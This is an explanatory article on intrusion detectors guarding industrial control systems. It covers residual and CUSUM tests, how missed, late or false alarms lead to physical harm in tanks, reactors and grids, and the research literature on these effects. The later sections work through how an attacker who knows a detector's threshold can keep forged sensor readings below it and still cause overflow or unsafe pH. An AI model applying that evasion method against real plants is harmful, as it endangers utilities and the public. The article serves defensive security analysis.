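# When an Intrusion Detector Guarding an Industrial Control System Is Wrong: Physical and Societal Consequences

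## What does a security classifier do in front of a control system?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as treating drinking water or generating electricity. Engineers class it as operational technology (OT), meaning hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, rather than office information technology (IT). An intruder in a control system can steal or destroy files, as in an office network, but can also open a valve, stop a pump or hide a rising pressure from the staff. Many plants therefore run a security classifier, which is a rule, a statistical test or a learned model that labels network traffic, commands or sensor readings as normal or as an intrusion.

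A classifier can err by labelling an intrusion normal (a missed detection), raising the alarm too late, labelling normal operation an intrusion (a false alarm), or detecting a real abnormality but giving it the wrong cause (mislabelling). The effect on the plant depends on the process and on the coupling, which is how much the classifier's output changes the way the plant runs. For example, a false alarm has almost no effect if it is only logged, but it can interrupt a town's water supply if it triggers an emergency stop.

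### The control loop of a water tank

A single water tank can illustrate the parts of a control system. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues attacked such a tank in a room-sized experimental water treatment plant. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC opens the inlet valve when the level falls to 0.5 m and closes it when the level reaches 0.8 m. The tank overflows at 1.1 m. The actuators are the valve and the pump that draws water out. Each command changes the level, which changes the next reading, and the cycle repeats.

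People watch this loop from a level above it. *ProvICS* (Shibbir and Tosh, 2026) describes a test system built around a simulated chemical reactor. An operator screen collects every value from the PLC once a second, displays the plant's state and passes down the operator's new target values. A database called a historian stores the readings and sends no commands. Both the screen and the historian get their values through the PLC, so a false level reading can make a tank look normal in the control room.

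A plant with a serious hazard usually adds a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and logic that shuts the process down when it crosses a safety limit. For the tank this could be a float switch just under the rim with its own shut-off valve. As long as the switch shares nothing with the PLC, a forged level reading does not affect it.

Urbina and colleagues use four symbols to show where an attacker can interfere. At time k, z(k) is the true level, y(k) is the reported level, u(k) is the PLC's command, and v(k) is the actuator's actual movement. Without an attack, y equals z, v equals u, and the PLC's program computes u from y. A forged reading makes y differ from z, a hijacked valve makes v differ from u, and a tampered PLC sends commands that its proper program would never produce.

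### Watching the traffic and watching the process

The same few machines on a control network exchange the same kinds of message at the same intervals, month after month. A detector that watches traffic takes advantage of this regularity by comparing each message with signatures of known attacks or with a record of the network's normal traffic.

Such detectors usually work on a copy of the traffic to avoid disrupting the control system. Byrne, Abukhousa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* that probing an old controller can overload it and that even small timing disturbances can upset a control loop. Their detector reads from a network switch's copy port and has no address of its own, so it cannot send anything to the plant. In a one-hour laboratory test on two power meters, with more than 48,000 signatures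 active, it caught all 5,575 events that the team injected and lengthened the meters' average response time by at most 0.11 milliseconds. The attacks were noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a careful intruder. Because such a detector reads only a copy, it can raise an alarm but cannot block the original message.

A detector that checks only network traffic can also miss attacks. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) points out that an attacker who already controls a sensor or a PLC can put a false value in an ordinary message, sent from the right address at the right moment. To catch the false value, a detector has to check whether the readings make physical sense.

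The crudest detectors check each sensor reading against a lower and an upper limit. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MinMax, which takes each sensor's lowest and highest values from a record of normal operation, widens that range by a margin and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it. A forged reading of 0.6 m from an overflowing tank would pass. A better detector uses a model of the process to predict the next reading, then compares the prediction with the reading it receives. It can also run the model ahead of the plant to warn that the level is about to cross a safety limit.

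Both families include learned models, whose performance depends heavily on their training data. Wolsing and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on traffic from a miniature gas pipeline. It detected 98.7% of attack messages when trained on about 48,000 attack samples, but only about 44% when trained on 5,000. Three samples were enough to detect an attack that used a type of message absent from normal operation, while falsified sensor readings required far more. No water utility has thousands of recorded attacks on its own tanks. Models that learn from normal data alone don't need attack samples for training, but someone still has to choose the alarm threshold, usually without any attacks to test it on.

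Combining data sources helps detection. Shibbir and Tosh combined network messages, process readings and records of what programs did on the supervisory computer and the PLC. On their test system, this detected all 32 attack events with a false-positive rate of 1.40%. In one attack campaign, a simulated insider replaced the PLC's program and forged the sensor feedback, and the decisive steps appeared in the computers' records rather than in unusual network traffic.

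### Residuals, thresholds and CUSUM

For a water tank the model is simple bookkeeping. The level one second from now equals the present level, plus the water that flows in during that second, minus the water that flows out, divided by the area of the tank's base:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (Q_in(k) − Q_out(k)) / Area

Where the physics is more complicated, engineers fit a model to recorded data. Some fitted models use only past readings. Others also use the commands, so they can predict that the level will stop rising once the PLC closes the valve. Urbina and colleagues found that the models that include commands limited hidden attacks better.

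The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction, r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k), where ŷ(k) is the value that the model predicted. It is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. A stateless test judges each residual alone and raises an alarm when its size, |r(k)|, reaches a threshold τ. A stateful test accumulates residuals over time. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which starts at S(0) = 0 and follows the rule

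S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The constant δ allows for ordinary noise. Engineers set it a little above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so the sum S keeps falling back to zero. When S passes the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

Urbina and colleagues used δ = 2 mm for their tank. Suppose the stateless threshold is 6 mm and the CUSUM threshold is 10 mm. The plant runs normally for four seconds. Then, while the inlet is open and the level is rising by 6 mm a second, an attacker makes the sensor report a rise of only 1 mm a second. Without noise, each new residual has a magnitude of 5 mm.

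| Second | Size of residual (mm) | Calculation | CUSUM total (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 0 + 1 − 2) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | max(0, 0 + 0 − 2) | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | max(0, 0 + 3 − 2) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 2) | 0 |
| 5 (attack starts) | 5 | max(0, 0 + 5 − 2) | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | max(0, 3 + 5 − 2) | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | max(0, 6 + 5 − 2) | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | max(0, 9 + 5 − 2) | 12: alarm |

CUSUM raises the alarm in the fourth second of the attack. The stateless test never does, because each residual is 5 mm and the threshold is 6 mm. If the attack began with the tank at its 0.5 m mark, the water would reach the rim after 100 seconds, while the screen still showed 0.6 m. Those 100 seconds are the tank's time to unsafe state, which is how long the process takes to cross a safety limit after an attack starts if nobody intervenes. Lowering the stateless threshold to 4 mm would catch this attack but cause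 more false alarms whenever the sensor is noisy. CUSUM can also miss an attack, because the sum never rises if the attacker keeps every residual at 2 mm.

The same difference appeared on real equipment. In another stage of the experimental plant, a pump doses acid to control the water's pH. Urbina and colleagues set both tests to the same false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both tests raised the alarm when the researchers forged the pH reading, but only the stateful test did when they made the pump ignore its "off" command while reporting that it was off.

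A large residual shows only that the reading and the model disagree. A forged signal, a worn sensor or a sticking valve can cause it.

### From verdict to action

In the control-loop diagram of the 2016 survey by Urbina and colleagues there is a box marked "reconfiguration", through which the detector's output can alter the commands on their way to the plant. The idea comes from fault handling, where engineers have spent more than four decades designing systems that find a broken part and work around it. Those systems were meant for accidents and wear. With an intrusion detector at the input, the possible responses run from no effect on the plant to a complete stop:

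1. Logging. The detector records the event for someone to read later.
2. Alerting a person. An operator or security analyst sees the alarm and chooses what to do.
3. Blocking a command. A device in the path of the message refuses to pass on, say, an order to open the inlet.
4. Replacing a sensor reading with an estimate. The PLC goes on controlling the tank, using the model's predicted level in place of the suspect sensor.
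5. Resetting a device. The system restarts the PLC or reloads its program, which leaves the tank without its usual control for a while.
6. Shutting down the process. The pumps stop and the valves go to their safe positions.

Industry mostly stays at the first two. Wolsing and colleagues describe industrial detectors as leaving operators to analyse the alarm and start the countermeasures themselves. Even in office networks, where a wrong response is easier to undo, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes response as still a manual task. O'Reilly's *Why not intrusion prevention?*, an extract from a practitioner's book, advises keeping automatic blocking out of the industrial zone of the network altogether, because of false positives.

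Many plants have no detector of this kind to couple to the control system. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training company, and 49% had detection designed for control systems. Only 20% of respondents had full visibility at the level of site-wide supervision, 10% at operator screens, and 6% among the PLCs and field devices, which are closest to the machinery. Tools that automate the response to an alarm drew the least new investment of any technology in the survey, with 12% of respondents adding or expanding them in the past year. That figure counts recent purchases, and such a tool may only open a ticket, so the share of plants where a detector can move a valve is unknown and probably smaller. One of the integrators interviewed for *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026),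 a study of the Croatian firms that assemble these systems, said that the intrusion detection used in practice is at the IT level.

SANS repeated its survey in 2026 with 696 respondents. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of the incidents respondents reported, IT perimeter tools 31% and human operators 20%. It also notes that several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools. The percentages necessarily exclude incidents that nobody noticed.

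The coupling is sometimes stronger. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies and keep equipment in a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies. The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

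### The errors and their physical results

The table works through each error for the tank, on the assumption that no separate safety system steps in.

| Coupling | Missed | Late | False alarm | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The tank overflows and the log stays empty | The log entry appears after the spill | Water flows as usual | The tank overflows, and engineers later replace a sound sensor |
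| Alerting a person | The tank overflows while the screen looks normal | The operator closes the inlet with water already on the floor | The operator checks a healthy tank | A technician goes to repair the sensor while the tank fills |
| Blocking a command | A forged "open" command reaches the valve and the tank overflows | The block begins when the valve is already open | A genuine "close" command never reaches the valve and the tank overflows | The detector logs a forged command as a fault and lets it through, so the inlet opens |
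| Replacing a reading | The PLC follows the forged level and overfills the tank | The PLC gets a sound estimate after the overflow | The PLC drops a good sensor, and the level drifts with the estimate's error | The detector takes a hijacked valve for a bad sensor; the estimate assumes a closed valve and the tank overflows |
| Resetting a device | A tampered PLC holds the inlet open | The PLC restarts after the spill | The tank goes without control while a healthy PLC restarts | A healthy PLC restarts, then fills the tank by the same forged reading |
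| Shutting down | The inlet stays open and the tank overflows | The process stops after the spill | Customers lose their water for no reason | A worn sensor stops the supply, which stays off while staff look for an intruder |

The entries in the "missed" column barely change from row to row, because a response that waits for an alarm never starts. Coupling matters in the other columns. A false alarm is harmless in the first two rows, but from the third row on it can by itself cause the kind of damage the detector was meant to prevent.

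Whether an alarm comes too late depends on the process as much as on the detector. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents to the 2026 SANS survey caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from about half the year before. Those 24 hours start when the intruder gets in, while the 100 seconds a tank can take to overflow start when the false readings begin. An intruder may spend days or weeks on the network before touching the process, and an alarm before then still leaves an operator time to act. Once the false readings have started, the operator has 100 seconds to see the alert, believe it and close the valve.

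## How does a missed intrusion become physical damage?

An attacker can disturb a process by sending a false command that directly operates a valve or pump. The attacker can also falsify a reading, so that the controller responds correctly to wrong information and pushes the process the wrong way.

### From a false signal to a crossed limit

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) traces this chain in a simulated chemical reactor. Gas flows into the reactor continuously, and some of it leaves through a purge valve. A controller holds the pressure near 2,700 kPa by opening the valve when the pressure is too high and closing it when the pressure is too low. Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report a very low pressure, and the security classifier labels the reading normal. The controller closes the valve and keeps it closed because the reported pressure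 stays low, so the real pressure climbs. Above the safety limit of 3,000 kPa, the reactor may explode or its equipment may be damaged.

The controller doesn't give up, because of the way it calculates the valve position. It is a proportional-integral controller, which uses the present error e(k), meaning the target minus the reported value, and the sum of all the errors so far:

u(k) = K_p · e(k) + K_i · (e(0) + e(1) + … + e(k))

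K_p and K_i are constants an engineer tunes. In normal operation, the valve's movement changes the reading, the error shrinks and the sum levels off. A forged reading does not respond to the valve, so the sum keeps growing until the valve reaches the end of its travel. A frozen reading can have a milder version of the same effect. If the last value was slightly below the target, the controller keeps nudging the valve in one direction while the freeze lasts.

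A missed intrusion does not always cause physical damage. The controller may make little use of the forged sensor readings, the process may settle at a new level within safe limits, or a separate safety system may stop the process.

### The time condition

If nothing else breaks the chain, the plant avoids harm only when

detection time + decision time + action time < time to unsafe state

Detection time runs from the first false signal to the alarm. Decision time runs from the alarm to the order to act. Action time runs from the order until the process stops moving towards its limit, which can be well after someone presses the button. If the detector misses the intrusion, detection time is infinite, and the plant depends on something other than the classifier, such as an operator who notices a strange noise or a float switch with its own valve.

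Safety engineers already use a similar quantity, called process safety time, for ordinary failures. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* uses a definition from an international safety standard: the period from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. A common rule of thumb is that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half that period. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes the rule as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. For the water tank that overflows in 100 seconds, the rule would require a response in less than 50 seconds. If only 10 seconds are available, relying on an operator is impractical and the plant needs an automatic trip, according to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*.

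An attack can cause physical damage even when the classifier detects it, if the response takes too long. *RISK* (Abbas, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a water treatment testbed with a tank that holds 100 units and an alarm threshold of 90. In one attack, the level had reached 96 by the time the recovery procedure began. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and the level was rising by about 1.5 units a second, so the water would reach 96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5 units. The tank overflowed even though the alarm sounded and the response was correct.

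Abbas and colleagues searched for attacks of this kind on a miniature factory and on simulated chemical and water plants run by real PLCs. In 392 of the 517 scenarios they tested, the plant could not recover after the alarm came. The median time left at detection was 5 seconds in the factory, 7 in the water plant and 18 in the chemical plant. In 170 of the 392 cases, recovery failed because it pushed another part of the plant past a limit. For example, venting an overheated reactor can overload the equipment that cleans the gas.

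The team then replayed the 392 attacks with two published detectors switched on. One raised the alarm in time for 28% of them and the other for 20%. The attacks were chosen to use up the time available, so we can infer little from these results about how often a typical attack succeeds. Two older attack-generation tools, which ignore recovery time, produced unrecoverable cases in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios. Still, the replay shows that a detector can correctly detect an attack but do so too late to help the plant. When the researchers gave the testbeds earlier alarms and more gradual recovery steps, the 392 cases fell to 111.

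### A reactor that takes 20 hours to become unsafe

The reactor that Cárdenas and colleagues studied is much more forgiving. It is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard test problem. Two gases react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to make a liquid product. Purging gas wastes raw material, so the plant is cheapest to run with the pressure close to the 3,000 kPa limit.

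The simulated attacker controlled one sensor at a time and could make it report any value within its range. The highest or lowest value usually did the most damage. When the attacker made the pressure sensor report its minimum, the real pressure took about 20 hours to pass 3,000 kPa. No attack on the other two sensors tested, which measure the product flow and the share of one reactant in the purged gas, made the plant unsafe. In one run the attacker forged the purge-gas reading for 30 hours, and the plant returned to its normal state afterwards.

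Cárdenas and colleagues also cut off sensor data, leaving the controller with the last value it had received. In 20 runs of 40 hours each, with a cut-off lasting 20 hours, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. They concluded that the operator of this plant should worry more about falsified data than missing data, and protect the pressure sensor first.

A slow process also makes it easier to choose an alarm threshold. The researchers used CUSUM, the stateful test that adds up residuals. During an attack with a steady residual of size |r|, the sum grows by |r| − δ at each step, so the number of steps before the alarm is roughly

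n ≈ τ / (|r| − δ)

where τ is the CUSUM threshold. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay. Suppose the sensor reports 90% of a true pressure of 2,700 kPa. The residual is then about 270 kPa, and δ for this sensor was 4.1. A threshold of 5,000 gives an alarm after about 19 readings, and a threshold of 10,000 after about 38.

In the simulations, the number of false alarms fell exponentially as the threshold rose, while the detection delay grew linearly, as the theory predicted. Noise can push the sum over the threshold only through a run of unusually large residuals. Each increase in the threshold requires a longer run, which multiplies the probability of a false alarm by another factor below one.

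A threshold of about 4,900 for the pressure sensor produced one false alarm in twenty 40-hour runs. At 5,000, detection took 1.8 hours on average when the sensor reported 90% of the true pressure and 0.3 hours when it reported half. The team chose 10,000, which produced no false alarms and still detected attacks "within a couple of hours".

That delay is tolerable here. Cárdenas and colleagues cautiously estimated that the process would take 10 hours to become unsafe, and thought that a human response could take a couple of hours. If detection takes two hours and the response two more, six hours remain. In one simulated attack, the sensor reported half the true pressure, and the alarm came at hour 10.7 of the run. Without any response, the pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2, so the staff would have had 12.5 hours to act. On the 100-second water tank, the same detector would raise its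 alarm long after the tank had overflowed.

Small falsifications take longer to detect, but they also have less effect on the process. If the sensor reports 90% of the true pressure and the controller holds the reported value at 2,700 kPa, the true pressure settles at 2,700 / 0.9 = 3,000 kPa. With a smaller proportional error, it would settle below the limit however long the attack lasted. An attacker who knows the detector's threshold can increase the effect by varying the falsification over time, as the next section explains.

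### The full reactor model gives shorter times

Two years later, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, repeated the exercise on the full Tennessee Eastman model, a plant that makes two products from four gases in five linked units. They forged the readings of 16 sensors one at a time, once with a low value and once with a high one. They took both values from the range that the sensor shows during a heavy but harmless disturbance, so the forgeries were milder than the extremes used in 2011.

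Of the 32 attacks, 24 ended in an automatic shutdown. The table gives the time to shutdown for some of them.

| Forged sensor | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Feed rate of gas C | 21 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Stripper outflow | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Feed rate of gas A | 3 hours | No shutdown |
| Separator outflow | 7 hours | 6.5 hours |
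| Reactor pressure | 8 hours | No shutdown |
| Separator temperature | No shutdown | No shutdown |

Attacking the pressure sensor, the only dangerous one in 2011, was among the slowest ways to cause a shutdown. Forging its reading at the very end of its range made no difference. Forging the separator outflow reading the same way shut the plant down in 8 minutes.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two studies counted. The 2011 study counted a failure only if the pressure passed 3,000 kPa. The full model also shuts down when the reactor gets too hot or a tank gets too full or too empty, and liquid levels caused 15 of the 24 shutdowns. The reactor holds about 16 cubic metres of liquid, while the separator and the stripper downstream hold 4.9 and 4.4, so they cannot absorb a large swing from the reactor.

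The reaction rate also rises exponentially with temperature, so a small temperature error produces a large rise in pressure, and the purge valve is too small to relieve a rapid rise. Krotofil and Cárdenas also point to the different control strategies in the two models. Their version lacked the override controls that some other designs for this plant include, which take over a valve when the process nears a limit. The shorter times therefore come from one control design under one set of disturbances, but they show that the 20-hour figure does not hold even for a fuller model of the same plant.

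Missing data did more harm here, too. Krotofil and Cárdenas froze the pressure reading for 10 hours, starting at random moments, and the effect ranged from negligible to a shutdown. This range is consistent with the controller equation, since the outcome depends on how far the last reading before the freeze was from the target. Freezes shorter than 10 hours had little chance of making the plant unsafe, and those longer than 15 hours had a high chance.

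A detector that needs two hours is acceptable in the 2011 reactor, but in nine of these 24 cases it would raise its alarm after the shutdown. Diagnosis and repair also take time. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) builds a set of response decisions on a revised version of the full model, with faults in place of attacks. In this simulation, tracing a suspect network link takes 2 minutes, an operator's diagnosis 15 minutes, repairing a link 40 minutes and replacing an input module an hour. These durations are design choices, not plant measurements, but they are useful for a rough calculation. For the forged pressure reading that takes 8 hours, a diagnosis and an hour's repair leave 6 hours and 45 minutes for detection. For the forged temperature reading that takes 18 minutes, the diagnosis alone leaves 3 minutes for everything else.

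### Processes that leave seconds or milliseconds

Electrical grids are faster still, because they store very little energy between the generator and the customer. The main short-term reserve is the inertia of heavy spinning generators, which slow down when demand exceeds supply. Right after a sudden loss of generation, and before any control reacts, the frequency falls at a rate of approximately

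f₀ × (share of generation lost) / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the stored energy of rotation could supply the generators' full rated output. On a 50 Hz grid with H = 5 seconds, losing a tenth of the generation makes the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz a second. It would reach 48 Hz in 4 seconds. With half the inertia it would take 2. Jafari, Shahriar and colleagues (2021), in *False Relay Operation Attacks in Power Systems with High Renewables*, point out that inertia is declining as renewable generation grows, so the frequency drops faster after an imbalance.

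The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which was not a cyberattack, gives an idea of how much time operators have to respond when a grid starts to fail. According to a timeline by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), generators totalling 2.2 gigawatts disconnected in southern Spain within 20 seconds. Four seconds later, the frequency had fallen to 48 Hz and the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected. The two national grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

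Protective relays, which open circuit breakers when they detect a fault, act on an even shorter timescale. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) measured how long a defender in a digital substation would have before the breaker acted on a false message, and found about 13 milliseconds for false measurements and 6 milliseconds for a false trip message. No person can react that fast, so the breaker opens unless the classifier itself blocks the message.

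The need for speed also limits the choice of classifier. In the same testbed, a network detector recognised an attack in under 0.5 milliseconds, including the time the message took to cross the network, although recognising false measurements may take several messages. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) states that machine-learning detectors had not been shown to detect and mitigate attacks within the time a substation allows. It favours simple rules that check whether each message makes sense, because they add very little delay.

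### Why many misses do no harm

Inertia helps by stretching the time to unsafe state. For a tank with a steady imbalance between inflow and outflow, that time is

T = (distance to the limit × area of the base) / (inflow − outflow)

so a tank with twice the base area takes twice as long to overflow. Many attacks stop, or someone stops them, before that time is up. Krotofil and Cárdenas forged the reactor's pressure reading for 2 hours at a time with 8-hour breaks, and the controller brought the pressure back to normal within 3 hours of each attack. Similarly, *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) describes false frequency data fed to the controllers that balance generation across three areas of a simulated grid. A continuous attack caused swings of up to 0.25 Hz by the eighth control cycle. An attack of at most four cycles caused swings of up to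 0.15 Hz, and the grid became stable again after it ended.

Ordinary control also compensates for many disturbances without further intervention. Mohammadi Ruzbahani simulated faults in a plant and compared possible first actions by their results over the following three hours. In the main set of scenarios, waiting was at least as good as any other first action in about two thirds of the decisions. In some of the others, the wrong choice shut the plant down.

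Spare capacity works differently, because the process may never reach its limit. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and nobody noticed for four hours. Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025) reports that officials attributed the attack to Russia. The valve released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum flow, while the riverbed could take 20,000 litres a second, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), a notice from the US water sector's information-sharing centre. The extra water was about 2.5% of what the river could carry, so taking four days to notice would probably have been as harmless as taking four hours.

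Spare capacity costs money, however. Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an estimate that running the full reactor at least 100 kPa below its pressure limit raises costs by 5%. Running it closer to the limit is cheaper, but an attacker then needs a smaller pressure increase to reach the limit.

An independent trip can protect the equipment after both the classifier and the operators have failed, though production is usually lost. Abbas and colleagues simulated the steam boiler of a commercial fertilizer plant offline, using the plant's own PLC program and 12 days of operating records. In the attack they found, the alarm worked and the recovery procedure started at once, but the water level in the boiler drum kept falling. The boiler's protection system then shut it down, which kept the boiler safe but put the plant out of operation. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance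 so that operators intervene earlier.

Krotofil and Cárdenas warn that the reactor can explode if an attacker replays normal readings to the operators and also changes the safety limit or blocks the safety system's communications.

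## How much damage can an attack do while staying below the alarm threshold?

Most of the forged readings in the previous section were large enough that a detector comparing readings with a model of the process would eventually notice them. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can falsify readings by a smaller amount for longer, keeping the detector's statistic below the threshold. This is called a stealthy attack, and the damage it does depends on how far such small errors can move the process.

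### Why the detection rate says little

Researchers usually grade a detector by its detection rate, the share of test attacks that raise an alarm, which depends on the attacks they choose. Urbina and colleagues launched several random attacks on the acid-dosing stage of their experimental water plant, and CUSUM detected 100% of them. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and who kept every falsification under the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by definition. Neither rate measures whether the acid will damage the pipes.

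An adaptive attacker designs a new attack for each threshold, so lowering the threshold leaves the detection rate at 0%. In an ordinary evaluation, a lower threshold catches more attacks because researchers replay the same ones at every threshold. Lowering the threshold still reduces the damage an adaptive attacker can do, because the forged readings must stay closer to normal physical behaviour.

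Urbina and colleagues therefore proposed to judge a detector by two other quantities. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can impose on a variable that matters, such as the water level. The other is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate from a run without attacks:

E[T_fa] ≈ (duration of the run) / (number of false alarms)

Raising the threshold lengthens the time between false alarms but lets a hidden attack cause more deviation in the physical process. Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the better one lets a hidden attack cause less deviation. An evaluation needs to measure both the time between false alarms and the deviation, because a detector could avoid every false alarm by never raising an alarm, or leave no attack undetected by raising one at every reading.

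The time between false alarms can be a clearer measure than the false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a detector that judges one reading a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day.

### How hidden errors add up

Suppose a controller holds the reported level of a tank at 0.8 m, which is 0.3 m below the rim. Each second, an attacker makes the sensor report slightly less water than the model predicts, and the controller adds water to make up the difference. The model starts its next prediction from the forged reading, so the residual no longer shows earlier errors. The gap between the true and reported levels grows each second by the new residual.

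Under a stateless test, every residual must stay below the threshold τ. After n steps, the gap is therefore at most

nτ

CUSUM subtracts δ at each step, so after n steps its sum is at least the total of the residuals minus nδ. The attacker has to keep it from passing τ, so

|r(1)| + |r(2)| + … + |r(n)| ≤ τ + nδ

The attacker can use up the threshold only once. After that, the gap can grow by no more than δ per step.

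A stateless test with a threshold of 0.01 m allows an overflow after 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 steps. A CUSUM test with τ = 0.05 m and δ = 0.002 m allows one after (0.3 − 0.05) / 0.002 = 125 steps. These settings are illustrative and not matched for false alarms, so they show how the two bounds grow, not which test is better.

| Steps | Largest hidden gap, stateless test (m) | Largest hidden gap, CUSUM (m) |
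|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.30: overflow | 0.11 |
| 60 | Already overflowing | 0.17 |
| 125 | Already overflowing | 0.30: overflow |

CUSUM permits the larger gap for the first six steps because the attacker can use the whole threshold at once. Five centimetres of water do no harm in this tank, but a sudden jump could do harm in a process that fails within a few readings. A plant can run both tests together, which limits the attacker to the smaller of the two gaps at every step.

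Over a long attack, δ matters more than the threshold. Doubling the CUSUM threshold to 0.1 m shortens the time to overflow from 125 steps to 100, while doubling δ to 0.004 m shortens it to 63. A more accurate process model leaves smaller residuals in normal operation, which allows a smaller δ and slows the attacker.

### Overflow and acid in the experimental plant

The tank in the experimental plant is slightly different because its PLC shuts off the water once the reported level reaches 0.8 m. To make the tank overflow, the attacker has to get the true level 0.3 m above the reported level before then. Suppose the level rises from 0.5 m by 6 mm a second, as in the example in the first section. With the CUSUM settings above, the reported level reaches 0.8 m after about 88 seconds, when the true level is about 1.03 m, and the inlet closes shortly before the tank would overflow. With the stateless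 threshold of 10 mm, the attacker can freeze the reading at 0.5 m. The residual is only 6 mm, so there is no alarm, and the tank overflows after 100 seconds.

Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks on the real tank, lasting 40 minutes on average, and counted false alarms during eight hours of normal operation. Under the stateless test, the attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented any spill at a threshold that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

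The figure of 170 minutes between false alarms is a rough estimate, because eight hours contain only about three of them. At that rate, a plant would have eight or nine false alarms a day. The researchers call this tolerable, which may be true if an operator only has to check a tank, but would not be if the plant stops its pumps at every alarm.

The acid-dosing stage was harder to protect. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. The team fitted three models to the recorded behaviour of this stage, one linear and two nonlinear, and used CUSUM with each. An attacker could push the pH below 5 undetected against all three. This took under 3 minutes against the linear model and the simpler nonlinear one, and over 5 minutes against the most complex.

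The extra minutes help only if something other than this detector detects the problem, such as a second pH probe that the attacker does not control. The team also compared the models at settings that produced a false alarm at least every two minutes, far too often for a working plant. With a usable threshold, the attacker would probably need less time.

The team recorded traffic at a large US water utility with more than 100 PLCs and inserted 10-minute attacks into the recording to test the detectors on the noise of a real plant. CUSUM again permitted less deviation than the stateless test for the same time between false alarms. Predicting each signal from a closely correlated signal as well as from its own past also helped, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two. The recording gives realistic false alarms, but it cannot show what the attacks would have done to the water supply.

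The control algorithm also affects the damage. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which the attacker changed the commands to a generator but left the frequency readings genuine. A controller that reacted only to the present error left the frequency well away from 60 Hz. A proportional-integral controller, which also adds up past errors, brought it back to 60 Hz, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Adding up past errors was harmful in the reactor with the forged pressure reading, but it helps when the readings are true and the commands are false. When the attacker forged the frequency readings instead, the long-term deviation was the same with both controllers.

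### Stealthy attacks on the simulated reactor

The simulated chemical reactor from the previous section gave a more reassuring result. Cárdenas and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the detector's model, its parameters and the controller's commands, and asked whether the attacker could raise the pressure above 3,000 kPa without triggering an alarm.

If the attacker adds the same error to every reading and wants to stay hidden for n readings, the CUSUM bound limits each error to

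τ/n + δ

For the pressure sensor, τ was 10,000 and δ was 4.1. With these values, the longer an attack had to stay hidden, the less it could falsify each reading. It could falsify each one by about 104 kPa if it had to stay hidden for 100 readings, but by only about 14 kPa if it had to stay hidden for 1,000.

The team also simulated attackers who varied the error over a 20-hour attack. Some forged the largest possible error at the start. Because the reactor responds slowly, the pressure had only begun to change when the CUSUM reached its threshold. From then on, the attacker could add only tiny errors, and the plant kept running normally. Attacks that began with small errors and saved the largest for the end had more effect.

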